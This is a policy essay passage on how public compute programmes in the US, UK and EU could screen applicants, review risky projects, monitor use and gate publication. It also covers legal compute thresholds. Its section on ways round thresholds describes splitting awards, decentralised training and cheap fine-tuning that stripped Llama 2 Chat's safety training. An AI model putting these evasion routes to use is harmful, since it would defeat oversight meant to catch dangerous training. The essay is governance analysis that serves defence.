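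### The case for using compute as a control

Sastry and colleagues argue more broadly that governments can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. One reason is that the owners of chips can turn users away. A large training run is also hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Officials can count chips and operations, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

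Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties would let governments see who is training large models, steer compute towards useful work, and enforce rules against reckless training. Their examples range from an international register of AI chips to a system that requires several parties to approve a risky training run before it starts. They disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable.

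A public programme can set conditions on the use of its compute much more easily than a government can supervise private data centres. It already decides who uses its chips, so it needs no new law or special hardware. But it controls only its own awards, and an applicant with enough money can go to a commercial cloud instead.

### Who is applying, and for what

Identity checks make it harder to get chips under a false name, on behalf of a sanctioned organisation, or through a colleague's account. Many of NAIRR's machines belong to ACCESS, whose users must agree to its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) every year. Each person may have only one ACCESS identity, and project leaders must vet everyone they add. Since October 2025, ACCESS (2025) has also excluded anyone associated with organisations on several government lists, including the Entity List.

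In Britain, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* gives each user of Isambard-AI a separate identity for each project, normally tied to a login from the user's own institution. New York's Empire AI goes further by normally requiring users to live in the United States and barring logins from certain countries.

These checks are little trouble for most professors, but an independent researcher may be unable to apply at all, since neither NAIRR nor UKRI accepts Gmail addresses. The checks also burden foreign scientists more. The Chinese doctoral student could use ACCESS machines through her American university, but probably not if she still held a post at a listed university in China. ACCESS's notice doesn't define "associated with", so a nervous administrator might exclude her because of an old degree.

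Knowing who an applicant is doesn't show whether their project is dangerous, so a programme also has to review the project's purpose. Britain comes closest to reviewing for misuse, since reviewers for the *AI open access call* and the Innovator route judge how applicants will manage ethical issues. Elsewhere the published criteria are mostly about quality. For one of its AI calls, EuroHPC JU, which runs the European programme, lists excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation.

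None of these criteria mentions help with hacking or biological weapons. A careful British reviewer could raise these risks under ethics, but a less careful one might accept an application that discussed only privacy and bias. The omission is more surprising in the start-up route, because Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* names "dual-use systems", which have both civilian and military uses, as a focus area. It offers up to 1 million GPU-hours per company. The fund carries out due diligence, but its four published criteria cover strategic relevance, plans for growth, technical quality and need for compute.

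Reviewing a project's purpose takes time and can spread dangerous information. Applicants to the British open access call review one another's proposals, so a team that explained exactly how its model might help someone make a pathogen would be telling several competitors. A specialist who has agreed to keep that part confidential should review it instead.

### Closer review for larger awards

A programme can't review every request thoroughly, and most don't need it. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Anderljung (2022) proposed tiered access, in which larger awards of compute get closer review. Five weeks later, they made the same recommendation to the British government in *Future of Compute Review* (2022).

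Under their proposal, someone who wants a small amount of compute would describe the project and sign a code of conduct. The programme would occasionally spot-check whether people were using the chips for their stated purpose.

Developers of the largest projects would also have to follow the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and agree in advance on how they would publish and use the model. The programme could require an outside audit or a red-team exercise, in which specialists try to make the model do harm. It could also give a few dozen researchers early access and pay those who found serious flaws. If the finished model were very capable, the developers could offer it through structured access instead of publishing the weights.

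Heim and Anderljung chose compute as the trigger because models tend to improve with it, and more capable models can do more good and more harm. Compute is also easy to measure before a project begins, while a model's eventual uses are hard to predict. They cite a drug-discovery tool that scientists repurposed to search for toxic molecules. It generated several that the scientists predicted would be more toxic than publicly known chemical weapons.

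They admit that the thresholds would be difficult to set. They suggest starting with a fraction of the compute used to train the most advanced models, with different thresholds for different fields. In 2022 Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb. If the programme had set its threshold at 1 per cent of that, full review would have started at 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, or about 18,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed. By 2025 Grok 4 would have raised the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.5 million GPU-hours. Britain's largest award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would have received full review under the 2022 threshold but not under the 2025 one, although the model it could train would be no safer.

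A fixed threshold avoids this problem but covers more ordinary projects as chips get cheaper. A programme could start with a fixed number of GPU-hours and change it only after examining what models trained with that much compute can do.

Programmes already sort requests by size, though mainly to save administrative work. According to Adra (2025), a European association for AI, data and robotics, EuroHPC handles small and medium requests from companies in order of arrival and sends large ones to an expert panel. In Britain, a staff member lightly reviews Gateway requests, while other applicants review larger projects. Adding a few questions about dangerous abilities to the review of larger requests would be fairly simple.

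### Security, monitoring and publication

Securing the machine protects against people who steal a model's weights or break into someone's account. Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, Isambard-AI's users are responsible for protecting their own files and accounts, and may not use it for work classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest British security level. According to the NAIRR Pilot, each provider in the American pool sets its own security. Some machines belong to NAIRR Secure, a separate effort for sensitive data such as medical records.

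Strong security slows research. Scientists like to install their own software, move files freely and let colleagues log in from abroad, and a locked-down machine prevents much of this. These restrictions are worthwhile mainly for a model that is too risky to publish.

Checks during use can catch someone who wins time for one project and runs another. The University of Bristol can demand information about a user's files to verify compliance, halt a program to protect the system or other users, and suspend an account. Routine monitoring seems to be aimed more at reallocating unused time. UKRI says in its *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* that it will regularly monitor how much of their awards fellows use, so that it can offer the rest to others. Such monitoring would reveal little about misuse, because GPU use looks much the same whether a model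 is learning Romansh or learning to write exploits.

Releasing compute in stages, as the Innovator route did, could be more useful. Under UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, a team without an earlier award had to spend its first month showing that its plan worked, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours, before it received the rest of its compute. A programme could also test an early checkpoint for dangerous abilities at that point. This would delay the team by a few days, but it is much better to stop a bad project after 10,000 GPU-hours than to discover the problem after 150,000.

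A review before publication is the last opportunity to prevent harm. Current terms mostly encourage publication instead, because they treat openness as the return on public money. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, NAIRR projects must produce results that are "open and publishable", and teams should make their products public "to the extent possible". Isambard-AI's users promise to share useful results with the public. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* offers any European organisation time for open science, which means making the results openly available.

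| Tool | United States (NAIRR and ACCESS) | United Kingdom (AIRR) | European Union (EuroHPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Institutional email, government lists | Institutional login, due diligence | Organisation from a participating country |
| Purpose | Scientific merit and feasibility | Merit, plus ethics in larger research calls | Excellence, impact and implementation |
| Closer review of larger awards | Faster route for small requests | Yes | Yes, for companies |
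| Dangerous abilities as a published criterion | No | No | Not among the three criteria |
| Publication | Required | Required for research under Bristol's terms | Required for open science |

A careful team could probably meet these terms by publishing a paper, which counts as a result, and withholding the model's weights. But the decision is largely the team's own, since none of the terms requires anyone else to approve the release of a dangerous model. A programme could fix this by requiring publication by default and letting a small panel delay or restrict the release of weights if tests showed a serious danger.

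This review would delay honest users. If a doctoral student waits three months for permission, a competitor may publish her result first, so the panel needs a deadline, and most projects should not need its approval at all.

### Compute thresholds in law

Whatever conditions a programme sets, developers of very large models already have duties under the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The developer can argue that the model is safe despite its size, and the Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a smaller model that is unusually capable. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but only below the threshold.

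Apertus comes fairly close:

6.74 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10²⁵ ≈ 67 per cent of the threshold

The further training for Apertus 1.5 also counts towards the threshold. By the rule of thumb, the 2 trillion extra tokens added about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to the larger model's total, bringing it to roughly 76 per cent of the limit. The original would have crossed the threshold if the Swiss team had trained it on about 22 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. It would have been somewhat better, but not suddenly dangerous. Olmo 3.1 beats Apertus 1.5 at programming with far less compute, which also shows that compute is only a rough guide to ability.

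California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A training run of that size would take about 70 million GPU-hours at 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, or nearly 18 months of Isambard-AI's entire capacity, so the law has no practical effect on what today's public programmes train.

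The United States briefly had a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Sastry and colleagues describe a 2023 executive order that required developers to report these models if training used more than 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for general models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Neither the EU nor California has a separate threshold for biological models.

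### Three applications

Suppose a programme receives three requests. A student wants 500 GPU-hours to switch off parts of Olmo 3 and see which tasks the model can no longer do. A biology group wants to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of genetic sequence, including sequence from viruses that infect people. A consortium wants 8.8 million GPU-hours to train another general model the size of Apertus and publish everything.

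| Check | Interpretability study | Biology model | Large general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 840 GPU-hours | about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Purpose | A paragraph, read by staff | A biosecurity specialist | An expert panel |
| Security | Ordinary | Restricted until tests are complete | Ordinary, unless tests show a danger |
| During use | Perhaps a spot check | Check of the data before training | Tests of early checkpoints |
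| Publication | Immediately | Paper first, weights after tests | After comparison with other open models |

The student should get her compute time within days. Olmo 3 is already public, so any further review would only waste her time and the programme's.

The biology model needs the most careful review, although it would use only about one-eightieth of the compute in the old American threshold for biology and less than an eight-thousandth of the EU's general threshold. In Britain the group could apply through Gateway, the route with the least review. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* says the Gateway criteria cover novelty, expected benefits and fit with government priorities. Applicants also submit compliance information, but assessors don't score it. Tiered access based only on compute would therefore miss the project most likely to need careful review.

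The application form could include one question on whether the project will train a model on pathogens, toxins or methods of attacking computers. If the applicant answers yes, a specialist would review the request, whatever its size. The specialist might suggest leaving viruses that infect people out of the training data if the group doesn't need them. Otherwise, she could approve the project on condition that the group tests the model against those already available before releasing the weights. This might delay a group that studies plant viruses by a week or two, which seems acceptable.

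The consortium's model warrants a thorough review mainly because it is expensive to train. Like Apertus, it would probably add little marginal risk, but the consortium should still check this, separately for hacking and biology. AISI's most expensive comparison cost $85 per attempt. At that rate, 50 attempts on a simulated network would cost about $4,000, plus the specialists' time. That is very little compared with the tens of millions that the training run would cost.

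### Ways round a threshold

Thresholds counted in FLOP also become less useful as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, as Pilz and colleagues report for image recognition, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need about 6 × 10²³ in three years. A developer could then match it while staying well below the EU's threshold. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so thresholds can keep covering them. Covering those models helps if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but much less if an ability is dangerous in itself.

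Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than any threshold. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Apertus, a third would be about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Britain's largest award could supply.

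An applicant can also divide a large request into small ones. UKRI lets a researcher submit any number of Gateway applications, as long as each project stands alone. Five awards would provide 50,000 GPU-hours, the minimum for the open access call, without the ethics questions that larger projects face. An official who added up a team's awards would notice this, unless the team had also applied in other countries.

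Developers can avoid having a single gatekeeper by spreading one training run over many sites. Each site trains by itself for a while and then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. If one data centre refuses to take part, the rest can continue.

The largest run of this kind that developers had made public by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training. By the rule of thumb, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one-fourteenth as much as Apertus and one-twentieth of the EU threshold. A group without its own data centre can therefore train a fairly large model, though one still very far from the frontier. A single company can spread much larger runs over its own data centres, but then the company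 decides who can take part.

A public programme can do little about training runs that pool chips from many contributors, except forbid its users to contribute the programme's chips to outside runs without permission. The developer's legal duties don't depend on where the chips are, though a regulator may struggle to decide who the developer is when anyone can join the run.

### Privacy and academic freedom

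Beyond the paperwork, critics of compute controls worry that records of what people compute can reveal private information, trade secrets or unpublished ideas, and that an official who decides who gets chips has power over which research happens. Sastry and colleagues also warn that governments could use control of compute to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that powerful companies might try to turn the rules to their own advantage.

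Their main answer is to exempt small-scale computing from the controls. They would also use technology that protects privacy, review the controls regularly, and apply them in advance only where acting after the harm would be too late. In early 2024, they estimated that renting enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. That is far more than any individual or university laboratory could afford, so rules at that scale would not affect ordinary researchers.

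This answer is less reassuring for a public programme, because its checks would be useful only if they started at much smaller sizes. A professor with four GPUs has no real alternative to a public machine, so refusing her request may end the project. That weakens the argument that nobody has to use the machine and that a funder may attach conditions to what it gives away. If the programme refuses her, it should give her written reasons and let her appeal to someone outside it. It can also limit routine monitoring to the amount of compute people use, and look at their files only when it has a specific reason.

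Vague rules probably threaten academic freedom more than a narrow rule about dangerous abilities does. Isambard-AI's terms forbid using the machine for "immoral purposes" or offensive behaviour, and the centre's policy forbids anything that brings the university into disrepute. A scientist who trains a model to produce racist abuse, in order to build a better filter, could arguably break all of these rules. The centre lets researchers work with extremist material if an ethics committee approves it first, but they then depend on the committee understanding their work.

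CLIMB (2025), a British research cloud used by microbiologists, has a better policy. It includes a clause that nothing in the policy is meant to limit academic freedom, and it allows research on controversial or sensitive material if the researcher's own institution approves it in consultation with CLIMB. A compute programme could adopt the same clause, list the few model abilities that need a specialist's approval, and leave all other lawful work to the researchers.
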